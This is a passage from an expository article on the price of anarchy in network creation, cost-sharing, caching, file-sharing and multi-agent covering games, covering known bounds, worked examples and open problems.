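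Suppose some node w is six or more links from u. A link from w to u would bring w closer to every node within two links of u, so there can be at most α such nodes. But there are at least n/(2α) of them, which is more than α if α is below √(n/2). For such α, all nodes are therefore within five links of u, and the price of anarchy is at most 6.

For higher prices, Demaine and colleagues repeat a similar step until the neighbourhoods contain about half the network. If every node has more than Y nodes within k links, then every node has more than Y·n/α nodes within 3k + 3 links. If α is below n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε, each step multiplies the minimum neighbourhood size by at least n^ε, so about 1/ε steps are enough. The price of anarchy is then at most 4.667 × 3^(1/ε) + 8, with 1/ε rounded up. This limit doesn't grow with n, but it rises quickly as ε shrinks, from 50 at ε = 1/2 to about 276,000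 at ε = 1/10.

When α is close to n, the factor n/α is about 1 and this step gives no growth. A modified step multiplies the radius k by about 5 and the number of nodes by about k·n/α, so the growth factor increases with each step. After i steps, the radius is about 5^i and the neighbourhood contains roughly 5^(i²/2) nodes. The neighbourhoods therefore reach the whole network after a number of steps proportional to √(log n), which limits the price of anarchy to 2^O(√log n), meaning 2 to the power of some constant times √log n. This bound grows more slowly than any positive power of n, but it is too large to be useful for networks of realistic size. For a million nodes, its main factor, 5^√(log₂ n), is about 1,300.

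| Link price α | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | At most 4/3 |
| 2 to (n/2)^(1/3) | At most 4 |
| Up to (n/2)^(1/2) | At most 6 |
| Up to n^(1−ε) | At most a constant that depends on ε |
| Close to n | At most 2^O(√log n) |
| Above (1 + ε)n | At most a constant that depends on ε |
| Above 2n | Below 5 |

These are upper limits, and the actual ratio can be much lower. For a fixed link price above 2 that isn't a whole number, it tends to 1 as the number of nodes grows. Nobody has found equilibria whose ratio grows without limit at any price, and researchers widely believe that a single constant bounds the ratio at all prices. Demaine and colleagues point out that the unresolved prices near n are perhaps the most interesting, because a link then costs about as much as a node would pay to be one step closer to every other node.

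### The tree conjecture

The last row of the table comes from work on the tree conjecture. Since equilibrium trees cost at most five times the optimum, Fabrikant and colleagues hoped to show that every equilibrium is a tree once α exceeds some fixed number. They excluded equilibria that nodes can leave through a series of changes, none of which raises the cost of the node making it.

The ring of five hubs is one of the excluded equilibria. A hub can swap its link in the ring for a link to the hub after next without changing its cost. The hub behind it then gains by dropping its own link in the ring, which saves 7 and adds only 4 to its distances. *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game* (Albers, Eilts and colleagues, 2006) disproved the conjecture with equilibria that cannot be broken in this way.

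The revised conjecture is that every equilibrium is a tree if α is greater than n. The threshold can't be much lower than n, because researchers have found equilibria with cycles at α = n − 3. Albers and colleagues proved that every equilibrium is a tree for α of at least 12n log n. Later papers lowered this bound to 273n, 65n, 17n, 4n − 13 and 3n − 3. Dippel and Vetta (2023), in *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture*, lowered it to 2n, so the conjecture remains unproven only for α between n and 2n.

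When links are expensive, an equilibrium network has no short cycles. If the price α of a link is above 2(n − 1), where n is the number of nodes, every node on the shortest cycle buys exactly one of the cycle's links. At least one of these nodes needs its link for its shortest paths to at most half of all nodes. If the cycle has c links, dropping that link would lengthen each of those paths by at most c − 2, because the node could go round the cycle the other way. The node therefore keeps the link only if (c − 2)n/2 is at least α, so c must be at least 2α/n + 2. When α is above 2n, every cycle has at least seven links. Dippel and Vetta then show that nodes with links that close a cycle must be far apart, and counting the links on cycles leads to a contradiction.

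Àlvarez and Messegué (2018), in *On the Constant Price of Anarchy Conjecture*, proved that for α above (1 + ε)n, every equilibrium either is a tree or has a longest distance below a fixed limit. Equilibrium trees cost at most five times the optimum, and the bound of d + 1 covers the other networks, so the price of anarchy is constant in this range even without the full conjecture.

### Paying for the greatest distance

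In another version of the game, a node pays α per link plus its distance to the farthest node, instead of the sum of its distances. This version suits nodes that care about their worst delay. The star is again the natural benchmark, and when α = 1 its total cost is 3n − 2, or almost 3 per node.

By 2022, researchers had shown that the price of anarchy in this game is at most 3 for link prices above 19 and at most 2 for link prices below 2/(n − 2). For prices in between, the general upper bound was again 2^O(√log n), and many expected a constant bound. In September 2026, *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel 2026) proved that no constant bound exists. At a link price of exactly 1, some equilibria cost at least 2^(√(log₂ n) − O(log log n)) times the optimum, which matches the upper bound apart from the constant in the exponent. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found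 the construction and all the proofs, and Schlegel checked them.

The construction starts from a network by Lavrov, Loh and Messegué, in which almost all nodes are equally far apart. Its nodes are words of k letters in which no letter appears twice in a row. Each word has links to the words that differ from it only in the last letter, and to the word obtained by swapping the two letters of its alternating ending. For example, p-q-r-q-r has a link to p-r-q-r-q.

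To change a word into one that shares no letters with it, the first letter has to change, which is possible only when the whole word alternates between the old first letter and the new one. Reaching that arrangement takes as many moves as changing a word one letter shorter, and so does completing the new word afterwards. The distance is therefore 1 for one letter, 3 for two, 7 for three and 2^k − 1 for k letters, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and no two words are farther apart.

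Schlegel then makes two copies of every word, labelled 0 and 1. Each link between two words becomes two links, each joining copies with different labels. A new node is then placed in the middle of every link and buys both halves, so the word nodes buy nothing. Every node in the finished network is exactly R = 2^(k+1) links from the node farthest from it.

No node can gain by changing its links, because the alphabet is very large. The nodes at the other ends of a few new links contain only a limited number of letters, so some word made entirely of other letters is still far from all of them. A single new link therefore shortens a word node's greatest distance by at most 1, which is what the link costs, and further links don't shorten it enough to cover their cost. A middle node that keeps only one link saves 1, but its greatest distance rises by at least 1.

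Every node thus has a cost of at least R, compared with about 3 in the star, so the ratio is more than R/3. The number of nodes is roughly 2 to the power k², while the ratio is roughly 2 to the power k. The actual numbers show how slowly the ratio grows:

| Letters per word | Letters in the alphabet | Nodes | Greatest distance | Cost divided by the star's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 59,280 | 8 | 3.3 |
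| 3 | 105 | 120 million | 16 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 267 | 1.3 trillion | 32 | 11.3 |

These equilibria aren't strict, meaning some node can change its links without increasing its cost. A word node can buy one link to any word node with the other label, which costs 1 and reduces its greatest distance by exactly 1. If the link price were slightly lower, the node would gain, and the network would no longer be an equilibrium. The same indifference makes the worst routing games fragile. The result therefore shows that no constant bound exists, but not that networks of this kind are likely to form. Schlegel lists as an open question which other link prices have an unbounded price of anarchy.

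The result doesn't settle the game with total distances. A middle node that drops one of its two links mainly gets two steps farther from word nodes with one of the two labels. With three-letter words, these are only about one node in 106. Dropping the link therefore raises the node's greatest distance but barely changes its average distance, so the node would drop it if the game counted total distance. Schlegel calls the total-distance version at prices proportional to n the most important open problem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which presents results by an unreleased OpenAI model selected from the manuscripts that were public on October 7, 2026, doesn't include a result on this problem.

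### Peer-to-peer networks and links of different lengths

Counting links is a crude measure of delay, because a link across an ocean is slower than one across a city. In 2006, Thomas Moscibroda, Stefan Schmid and Roger Wattenhofer studied peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers exchange data directly, and let the delay between two peers depend on where they are. Each peer's cost is α for every neighbour it keeps, plus its stretch to every other peer. The stretch is the delay along the network's path divided by the delay of a direct connection.

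At an equilibrium, no stretch can exceed α + 1, because a peer would otherwise gain by adding a direct link, which reduces the stretch to 1. The total cost is therefore at most (2α + 1)n(n − 1), even if every peer links to every other. Every peer needs at least one link and no stretch is below 1, so the optimal total cost is at least n(α + n − 1). The price of anarchy is thus below both 2α + 1 and 2n. Moscibroda and colleagues showed that it grows in proportion to the smaller of α and n in the worst case. They also found sets of peers with no pure equilibrium, so that selfish peers keep changing neighbours forever, even if nobody joins or leaves.

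The price of anarchy also grows with α if a link costs α times its length and nodes pay for their total distance to the other nodes. Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand (2025) report in *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* that it lies between (α + 2)/2 and 2(α + 1).

A badly placed hub is enough to reach the lower figure. Suppose that α is 10, many outer nodes each lie 0.2 from a point C, and another node, U, lies 1 from C on the other side. A node at C would be an ideal hub, with a link price of 2 per outer node and any two outer nodes 0.4 apart. If U has bought links to every node instead, each link to an outer node costs 12 and any two outer nodes are 2.4 apart, so with many nodes the total cost is about six times the optimum.

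No node gains by changing its own links alone. An outer node that buys a link to C pays 2 and gets 2 closer to C, but no closer to anyone else, because the others still connect only through U. A link to another outer node costs 4 and saves 2 in distance. In the game without lengths, a node can escape a bad position by buying a link to a central node. Here, a link to C brings no net gain until other nodes link to C too.

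### Links that need two buyers

Two Internet providers exchange traffic directly only if both agree. Likewise, in the bilateral version of the game, both nodes must agree to a link, and each pays α for it. A network is stable if no node gains by dropping a link and no two nodes would both gain by adding one between them.

Demaine and colleagues showed that when both ends pay for a link and nodes care about total distances, the price of anarchy is proportional to √α for link prices α up to n, and to n/√α above that. It is largest near α = n, where it is of order √n, far above the limit for the game with a single buyer. A remote node may want a link to the centre, but the centre refuses because it would pay just as much to get closer to only a few remote nodes.

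Gawendowicz and colleagues study networks that no group of nodes can change to the benefit of all its members. When each link has one buyer and all links have equal length, such networks cost at most twice the optimum for α ≥ 2. With two buyers per link and arbitrary link lengths, cooperation doesn't help, because such networks can still cost α + 1 times the optimum. If a direct link is never longer than a detour, as with real distances, cooperation within groups reduces the worst ratio from order α to order √α for α up to n.

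### Short distances at too high a price

Selfish nodes can also overspend on links. *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) studies nodes that want as many others as possible within two links, as people in a social network may benefit from friends of friends but not from strangers. A node's cost is α for each link it buys plus 1 for each node more than two links away. In every equilibrium, no two nodes are more than three links apart, whatever α and the number of nodes n. The price of anarchy can still grow in proportion to log(n/α).

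Their example has a core of 2k + 1 nodes, each linked to k others, where k is even. For every choice of k + 1 core nodes, a group of outer nodes buys links to exactly those. Any two such choices share a core node, so all outer nodes are within two links of one another. If an outer node drops a link, it keeps k, and some group is linked only to the other k + 1 core nodes, which puts that group more than two links away. If the group has at least α members, the node loses at least as much as it saves.

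In the equilibrium with k = 4 and α = 1.5, nine core nodes and 252 outer nodes buy a total of 1,278 links. A star would need only 260 and would also put every node within two links of every other, so the equilibrium costs 4.9 times as much.

### Sharing the price of a link

In all these games, somebody pays the full price of a link that others use for free. Under fair cost sharing, the users of a link instead split its price equally. Each player picks a path through the network from a source to a destination, and the social cost is the total price of all the links in use. A player's cost falls when others use the same links, whereas congestion would raise it.

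Like the offices in the first section, players can get stuck on an expensive line, and with n players this equilibrium can cost almost n times the optimum. The ratio can't be higher than n. Any player could switch to its path in the optimal network, and even paying for that path alone would cost it no more than the entire optimal network. At equilibrium no player can save by switching, so each pays at most the cost of the optimal network, and all n together pay at most n times that.

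The best equilibrium can also be worse than the optimum. In another example, ten players want to reach the same destination. A shared link to the destination has a price of 1.01, and all the players can reach its start for free. Each player also has a private link to the destination, priced at 1 for player 1, 1/2 for player 2, and so on down to 1/10 for player 10. All links are one-way.

Suppose ten players can either split the price of a shared link, 1.01, equally or buy private links, with player i's private link priced at 1/i. The total price is lowest, at 1.01, when everybody shares. But player 10 then pays 0.101 and would pay only 0.1 for its private link, so it leaves. The other nine now pay 0.112 each, and player 9 leaves because its private link costs 0.111. This continues until player 1 is left paying the full 1.01 and switches to its own link for 1. In the only equilibrium, everybody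 uses a private link, at a total price of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93.

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the price of stability with n players is at most the n-th harmonic number, H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. H(n) grows like the natural logarithm of n and is about 7.5 for a thousand players and 14.4 for a million.

The proof uses a potential like the one for routing games. A link with price c and k users contributes c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), where the last term, c/k, is what the k-th user pays on joining. When a player changes its path, the potential changes by the same amount as the player's own cost, so a choice of paths that minimises the potential is an equilibrium.

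For any choice of paths, the potential is at least the total price of the links in use, and at most H(n) times that price. Let N be the choice of paths with the lowest potential Φ, and let O be the optimum. Then

cost(N) ≤ Φ(N) ≤ Φ(O) ≤ H(n) · cost(O)

The argument also applies when a designer sets up the optimal network and the players then change paths one at a time to save money. Each change lowers the potential, so wherever they stop, the network costs at most H(n) times the optimum.

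The potential limits only the cost of equilibria that players reach from a low-cost starting network. Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016), in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, report results for other conditions. If players join an empty network one by one, each on its cheapest path, and then adjust, the final cost exceeds the optimum by at most a factor that is a power of log n. If groups of players can switch together, as the offices on the expensive line would, even the worst equilibrium in a network with two-way links exceeds the optimum by only a factor of order log n.

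### Links that work in both directions

The example with private links no longer works if traffic can use every link in both directions. All ten players could travel for free to the start of the shared link and on to player 10's starting point, then share player 10's private link, which costs 0.1 in total. None of them would want to switch. Communication links usually work in both directions, so the price of stability may be much lower in practice than H(n).

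Some loss is still possible. Suppose that two players at A and B both need to reach T, that the links from A to T and from B to T cost 1.9 each, and that a link between A and B costs 1. The optimum uses the short link and one long link, for a total of 2.9. The player who relies on the short link pays 1 for it and 0.95 for half of the long link, a total of 1.95. Its own long link would cost 1.9, so it switches. In the only equilibrium, each player buys its own long link, for a total of 3.8, or 1.31 times the optimum. As the price of the long links approaches 2, the ratio approaches 4/3, the highest possible for two players with the same destination.

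For larger numbers of players, the gap between proofs and examples is wide:

| Players | Upper bound on the price of stability | Worst known example |
|---|---|---|
| Any sources and destinations | About H(n/2) | About 2.25 |
| One common destination | Of order log n / log log n | 1.862 |
| One common destination, with a player at every node | A constant | 1.818 |

Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014) proved the bound in the first row in *An $H_{n/2}$ Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*. They compare the equilibrium of lowest potential with the optimum and with n other arrangements. In each of these, one player keeps its equilibrium path, and the others travel along the optimal network to that path, follow it, and then continue along the optimal network. This lowers the bound by about 0.69, from 7.5 to 6.8 for a thousand players. Li (2008) proved the bound for a common destination.

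In 2013, Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli proved in *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design* that the price of stability is at most a constant when every node has a player. The potential function alone can't give a constant bound, even in this case. The proof instead chooses the order in which players move away from the optimum. When a player starts to use a new link, its neighbours in the optimal network can often save money by sharing it, and they then give up any new links of their own. New links of similar price therefore end up far apart in the optimal network, and the price of the optimal links between them limits the total price of the new ones.

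This argument works only if every node has a player. When players share a destination but some nodes have no player, a new link may lead to a node outside the optimal network, where no neighbours can take over the link. Freeman and colleagues extended the constant bound to networks in which no link joins two nodes without players. It is still unknown whether a constant bound holds for all networks with two-way links, with or without a common destination.

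## Storing and sharing files between peers

After peers build a network, some of them must store the files. A peer that stores a copy carries the whole burden, while every nearby peer can fetch it. Selfish peers may therefore store too few copies, just as they may build too few links when one node buys a link that others use.

### One file and two clusters

*Selfish Caching in Distributed Systems* (Chun, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game. Each of n nodes wants the same file and either stores a copy, at a cost of α, or fetches the file from the nearest copy, at a cost equal to the distance. Nodes have unlimited storage, so each file is a separate game.

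Suppose 100 nodes form two clusters of 50. Distances within a cluster are zero, the clusters are 9 apart, and the storage cost α is 10. If one node stores the file, its 49 neighbours can fetch it at no cost, and each of the 50 nodes in the other cluster has an access cost of 9. Storing a second copy would cost one of those nodes 10 and save it only 9, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 10 + 50 × 9 = 460. A planner would put one copy in each cluster, for a total cost of 20. The price of anarchy is therefore 23, and it grows linearly with the number of nodes.

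The nodes can't be steered to a better equilibrium, because none exists. If each cluster had a copy, either host would do better to delete its own and fetch the file from the other cluster for 9. Every pure equilibrium therefore has exactly one copy, and the price of stability is also 23.

The loss comes from splitting the benefit among many small players. If a single company ran each cluster, it would pay 10 to save 450, and both clusters would have a copy.

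### Distances and the shape of the network

A set of copies is a pure equilibrium exactly when every node is within α of a copy and no two copies are closer than α. Such a set always exists, and can be built by placing a copy on any node, crossing out every node within α of it, and repeating with the remaining nodes until none is left.

The ratio of an equilibrium's total cost to the optimum is at most n, because each node's cost is at most α, the cost of storing a copy, and the optimum includes at least one copy. If α is at most the smallest distance between nodes, every node stores the file and the ratio is 1. The ratio tends to peak when α first exceeds the largest distance, because selfish nodes then keep only one copy where a planner might keep several. For very large α, a planner also keeps only one copy, and the ratio is below 2.

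The shape of the network matters a great deal. In the table, neighbouring nodes are 1 apart, except in the two clusters.

| Network | Limit on the price of anarchy | Worst equilibrium in an example with 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked directly | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 2 | 1.97 (α = 2) |
| Square grid | Of order n^(2/3) | About 3 (α = 19) |
| Line | Of order √n | 5.05 (α = 100) |
| Two clusters | Of order n | 23 (α = 10) |

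On the line, a single copy at one end costs 100 to store and 4,950 to fetch, while five evenly spaced copies would cost 500 to store and 500 to fetch. In the star, selfish nodes store too many copies, with all 99 outer nodes keeping one when a single copy at the centre would be enough. The limit for the grid is loose because a 10-by-10 grid is only 18 steps from corner to corner.

Chun and colleagues also simulated 100 servers on two kinds of artificial Internet-like map. The worst equilibria they found cost about 3.0 times the optimum on one kind and 2.3 times on the other. On the second kind, the loss came mainly from copies in the wrong places, and the best equilibrium was close to the optimum.

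### Caches that fill up

Real caches have limited space, and requests usually follow a fixed path towards a server and stop at the first cache that has the file. *Selfish Caching Games on Directed Graphs* (Ma, Yeh and Huang, 2020) studies such networks, including caches run by competing companies and home routers in community wireless networks. It measures how much transfer cost the caches save, so its ratio is a share of the optimal saving.

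The share of possible savings that caches achieve at equilibrium can be close to zero. Suppose one node wants ten files about equally often and has space for one. A second node, on the path to the server, has space for the other nine but wants no files itself, so it gains nothing by storing them, and leaving its cache empty is an equilibrium. If nearly all the transfer cost arises between the second node and the server, the caches save only about a tenth of what they could, and the share falls further with more files. The second node would lose nothing by storing the files, so even a tiny payment would be enough to persuade it.

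The guarantee is much better when all nodes want the same files equally often. If requests also take unique shortest paths and never form a loop through the caches, the nodes achieve at least 1/k of the optimum, where k is the number of nodes on the longest request path. Longer paths weaken the guarantee because each node may store something of little use to the nodes behind it. With loops, a pure equilibrium may not exist.

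Ma and colleagues also describe a "cache paradox", in which adding a cache worsens the ratio. Suppose a node at distance 10 from a server requests one file six times a day and another five times, and has space for one file. It stores the more popular file, which is optimal and saves 60 units of transfer distance a day. Now somebody adds a cache with space for one file on the path, at distance 9 from the server. A planner would store the second file there and save another 45. The new cache's owner wants neither file and stores nothing, so the saving drops from 100% to 57% of the optimum. The ratio falls only because the optimum improves, and nobody is worse off, unlike when a link is added to Braess's network.

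### Free riders in file-sharing networks

Peer-to-peer file sharing gave millions of people the same incentive to take without contributing. Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, let users search one another's computers without a central server, and nothing obliged them to offer files. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, recorded its traffic for 24 hours in August of that year. Of 33,335 peers, 66% shared no files. The top 1% offered 37% of all files, and the top 20% offered 98%. Of the peers that did share files, about 63% never answered a search, probably because nobody wanted what they had.

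Later measurements of free riding conflict. *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network* (Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie, 2005) found that only 15% of the Gnutella peers contacted in June 2005 shared nothing. It cites earlier figures of 25% for Gnutella in 2002 and 68% for eDonkey, a rival network, and suggests that faster connections and encouragement from software makers had made users more generous. Yet *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005), published in the same month, reported that the network was deteriorating. Zhao and colleagues could contact fewer than a fifth of the 2.2 million peers, since most of the others were behind firewalls or had left. If those peers were less likely to share files, the true figure was above 15%.

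The number of free riders is a poor guide to the loss. In the two-cluster game, 98 of the 100 nodes store nothing at the optimum, and 99 store nothing at the equilibrium, where the social cost is 23 times as high. One well-placed copy can serve many people, and the models in *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* also show such networks working well despite a lot of free riding. Adar and Huberman worried that the few generous hosts would become overloaded, because each host can handle only a few downloads at a time. The caching game leaves out this limit.

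### BitTorrent's exchange rule

BitTorrent gives users a selfish reason to upload. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, explains how his program cuts a file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, which the peers downloading it exchange with one another. By default, each peer uploads to only four others at once. It favours those from which it is downloading fastest and reviews the choice every ten seconds. It also gives one peer a trial slot, regardless of how much that peer has sent, and moves the slot to another peer every 30 seconds. These trials help newcomers with nothing to trade yet to get started, and all peers to find better partners. Peers generally fetch the rarest pieces first, so that they have something others want.

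In the caching game, a node gains nothing when others fetch its copy. Under BitTorrent's rule, when a peer stops uploading, its partners soon stop uploading to it, and it has to rely on trial slots. Peers don't need to keep records of past exchanges or trust strangers, because each one chooses whom to upload to based only on what it is currently receiving.

The rule gives a peer no incentive to keep uploading once it has the whole file, and Cohen reports that users frequently stop at that point. The rule therefore works for a file that many people want at the same time, but it gives nobody a reason to keep a file that somebody may want next year.

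### Clients that give as little as possible

The rule also leaves room for cheating during the download. A peer either gets a slot or doesn't, so sending more than the amount needed for the slot earns it nothing more. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, estimated this excess from the upload capacities of about 300,000 addresses. A peer that sends 100 kilobytes per second to each partner could cut this to 15 and be only 1% less likely to get anything back. Cutting from 15 to 10 would reduce its chances by roughly 40%.

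BitTyrant is a client that tries to upload to each partner no faster than necessary to get data in return. It raises its upload rate by 20% for a peer that doesn't reciprocate and lowers it by 10% for one that has reciprocated for three rounds. It ranks peers by how much they send per unit received, and uses the capacity it saves to upload to additional partners. On 114 real downloads, run alongside an ordinary client with the same upload limit, BitTyrant was faster by a median factor of 1.72. A quarter of the downloads finished at least twice as fast.

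Each user gains by switching to BitTyrant whether or not others do, but average performance can fall if everybody switches. Slow peers depend on the surplus that fast peers give away, and a self-interested fast peer can withhold it. Ordinary BitTorrent was thus not at an equilibrium, and its good performance depended partly on people running the standard software unmodified.

Locher, Moore and colleagues, in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, built a client called BitThief that downloaded entire files without contributing any real data, even when no peer with a complete copy was present. Sherman, Stavrou and colleagues found in experiments on PlanetLab, a research testbed, that peers who don't upload can seriously degrade the system. Both studies measure gains and losses relative to ordinary BitTorrent rather than a planner's optimum, so they don't give a price of anarchy.

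### Paying a host

Money can reward a host that wants nothing from the peers it serves. In a second version of the caching game, Chun and colleagues let each node offer a payment to one other node, due only if that node stores the file. Each node also sets the total payment it requires to store a copy.

In the two-cluster example, storing the file costs a node 10 and fetching it from the other cluster costs 9, so a payment of 1 is enough to make the node a host. If its 49 neighbours offer 0.03 each, it receives 1.47 and its net cost is 8.53. If it hosts only for the full 1.47, any neighbour that withdraws loses the nearby copy and pays 9 to fetch the file. If both clusters do this, the optimum is an equilibrium, and the total cost is 20 because the payments cancel out.

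This works in any network. If a copy's users together gained less from it than its host needed as compensation, deleting the copy would lower the total cost, so a planner would not keep it. The users of any copy the planner keeps can therefore afford to pay its host, and the price of stability is 1.

Payments don't improve the worst equilibrium in this example. If nobody offers anything and every node without a copy demands 10, a node in the far cluster would have to pay the full 10 to save 9, so the outcome with a total cost of 460 is still an equilibrium. In some networks payments raise the price of anarchy, because they can sustain two badly placed copies less than α apart. Without payments, one of the hosts would delete its copy. In the simulations, payments brought the average equilibrium closer to the optimum, although in a few runs the nodes never stopped changing their offers.

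### Pooling data to train a model

Labelled training data is like a stored file in that one participant bears the burden of providing it and all benefit. In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, studied what happens when each organisation decides how many examples to label and cares only about accuracy on its own kind of cases.

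In their two-player example, the model needs one labelled example of each of two kinds of case. Suppose 98% of one clinic's cases are kind A and 2% are kind B, the other clinic's proportions are reversed, and each clinic wants an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If each clinic labels one random case, they cover both kinds 96% of the time, so two labels are enough. If the second clinic labels nothing, the first must label 149 cases to be 95% sure of including one of kind B. This is an equilibrium, because the first clinic can't meet its target with fewer labels and the second already meets its own. It costs about 75 times as much as the optimum if all labels cost the same, and the ratio grows without limit as the clinics demand a lower error rate.

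One label each is also an equilibrium here, so an organiser could propose it. But Procaccia and colleagues prove that in some cases even the best equilibrium is worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error rate the participants will accept. In other cases, no pure equilibrium exists.

The proposed remedy is for an organiser to decide how much each participant contributes and to pay each one exactly what its labels cost. Participants then have no reason to misreport what their data look like. Finding the cheapest set of contributions is NP-hard, but a linear program finds one whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The organiser has to pay for all the labels, whereas in the caching game the peers who use a copy pay for it.

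## Agents that see only part of what others do

In most of the games discussed so far, players could observe the effects of one another's choices, such as the delay on a link or the distance to the nearest copy of a file. Drones searching a disaster area with a damaged radio network may lack this information, so two of them may search the same place. How much efficiency the team loses depends on which drones can observe which others.

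### Covering a resource twice

In a covering game, each agent picks a resource from its own list, such as an area to search or a task to complete. The team receives a resource's value if at least one agent covers it, and additional agents add nothing.

The designer who programs the agents decides what each one tries to maximise. A common choice is the agent's marginal contribution, which is the total value minus the total without that agent. In a covering game, an agent then earns the value of its resource if nobody else covers it, and nothing otherwise. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning use the same rule under the name Wonderful Life Utility.

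Suppose agent 1 can cover resource A or B, worth 1 each, and agent 2 can cover A or a worthless resource C. If agent 1 covers A and agent 2 covers C, the total is 1. This is an equilibrium because agent 1 would earn no more by switching to B, and agent 2 would earn nothing by switching to A, which agent 1 already covers. The optimum is 2, with agent 1 on B and agent 2 on A, so the equilibrium achieves half of the optimum.

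This example doesn't depend on ties. If B is worth 0.99 and C is worth 0.01, both agents strictly prefer to stay where they are, and the equilibrium reaches only 51% of the optimum. The agents reach this equilibrium if agent 1 chooses first and the optimum if agent 2 does.

### Why every equilibrium reaches half of the optimum

The two-agent example is a worst case, because covering games with marginal-contribution payoffs belong to Adrian Vetta's utility games, in which every equilibrium reaches at least half of the optimum. In utility games, choices have diminishing returns, each agent's payoff is at least its marginal contribution, and the payoffs add up to at most the total value. Covering games meet the last condition because an agent receives a resource's value only if no other agent chooses it. Extra coverage also never lowers their total value.

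Let s be an equilibrium, s* the optimum, W the total value and U_i the earnings of agent i. Start from s and add the agents' optimal choices one at a time, while everybody also keeps its equilibrium choice. The final total is at least W(s*). Because of diminishing returns, agent i's optimal choice adds no more than it would if agent i gave up its equilibrium choice and switched alone, and that amount is at most U_i(s*_i, s_−i), because each agent earns at least its marginal contribution. Therefore

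W(s*) ≤ W(s) + Σ U_i(s*_i, s_−i)

≤ W(s) + Σ U_i(s)

≤ 2W(s)

The second line holds because no agent gains by switching on its own, and the third follows from the limit on total earnings. The first line is the smoothness inequality, so the bound also covers agents that randomise or learn.

A designer can do better with another reward rule. If two agents on the same resource each receive 0.4 of its value, agent 2 in the two-agent example would leave C for A, and agent 1 would leave A for B. Singh and Brown (2026) note in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* that the best rule for covering games guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimal value if every agent sees all the others.

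### Agents that cannot see one another

Suppose ten agents cannot observe one another at all, and each can cover either a common resource worth 1.01 or its own private resource worth 1. Every agent chooses the common resource, for a total of 1.01, while a planner would get 10.01 by sending nine of them to their private resources. With n agents, the total is about 1/n of what a planner would get.

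No reward rule can prevent agents that cannot see one another from all choosing the same resource. In *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022) consider agents that each choose between two resources of equal value. An agent that sees no others can judge only the resources themselves, so the one the rule makes it prefer may be the one available to every agent. Choosing at random would help, since ten agents would then cover about 60% of the optimal value on average. But an agent that maximises its own reward has no reason to choose at random if the shared resource is worth slightly more.

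### How the guarantee depends on the communication graph

The communication graph shows which agents can observe which others. Links may be one-way, so agent 1 may see agent 2 without agent 2 seeing agent 1.

With marginal-contribution pay, an agent in a covering game expects to earn a resource's value if it sees nobody else there. Two agents can both expect this at the same resource only if neither sees the other. Let α be the size of the largest group of agents with no links among them in either direction. At most α agents expect to earn the same resource's value, so all agents' expected earnings add up to at most α·W(s), and the bound in the last line of the proof becomes (1 + α)·W(s). Every equilibrium therefore reaches at least 1/(1 + α) of the optimum. The example with the common resource, applied to the same group, shows that no pay rule can guarantee more than 1/α.

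Singh and Brown proved more precise limits for particular graphs. The table applies them to ten agents in a covering game.

| Who sees whom | α | Guarantee with marginal-contribution pay | Limit for any pay rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody sees everybody | 1 | 50% | 63% |
| In each pair, only one agent sees the other | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Two separate teams of five | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| Three agents see nobody; the other seven see everybody | 3 | 25% | 25% |
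| Three agents see nobody, and nobody sees them | 4 | 20% | 25% |
| Nobody sees anybody | 10 | 10% | 10% |

A single missing observation lowers the limit from 63% to 50%, however large the team is. Suppose agent 2 can only cover resource A, worth 1.01, while agent 1 can cover either A or resource B, worth 1. If agent 1 can't see agent 2, it chooses A under any rule that rewards agents in proportion to a resource's value, and the team gets 1.01 instead of 2.01. More missing observations don't lower the guarantee further as long as at least one agent in every pair still sees the other.

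Other reward rules can perform much worse when links are missing. Vetta's conditions permit many rules besides marginal contribution, and Grimsman and colleagues proved that the worst share of the optimal value under these rules is exactly 1/(1 + τ) if the graph has at least one link. τ is the number of information groups, and agents belong to the same group if they all see one another and the same outsiders. Among 100 agents, removing 99 of the 9,900 one-way links can leave each agent in a group of its own, which lowers the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/101. The worst case uses a contrived rule that gives an agent full credit for a resource even when agents it can see already cover it.

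Grimsman and colleagues recommend consistent rules, such as marginal contribution, under which an agent's payoff from a given choice never rises when the agent sees more of the others. In one of their graphs, three of the twelve possible links among four agents are missing. The guarantee is 1/5 across all valid rules and at least 1/3 for consistent ones. For marginal contribution in a covering game it is still 1/2, because at least one agent in every pair sees the other.

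### Agents that choose once

Earlier research dealt with agents that choose only once, in a fixed order, each picking what adds most to the earlier choices it can see. Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, derived lower bounds on the result from the size of the largest fully linked group, and upper bounds from the number of colours needed to give linked agents different colours. ("Submodular" is the mathematical term for diminishing returns.)

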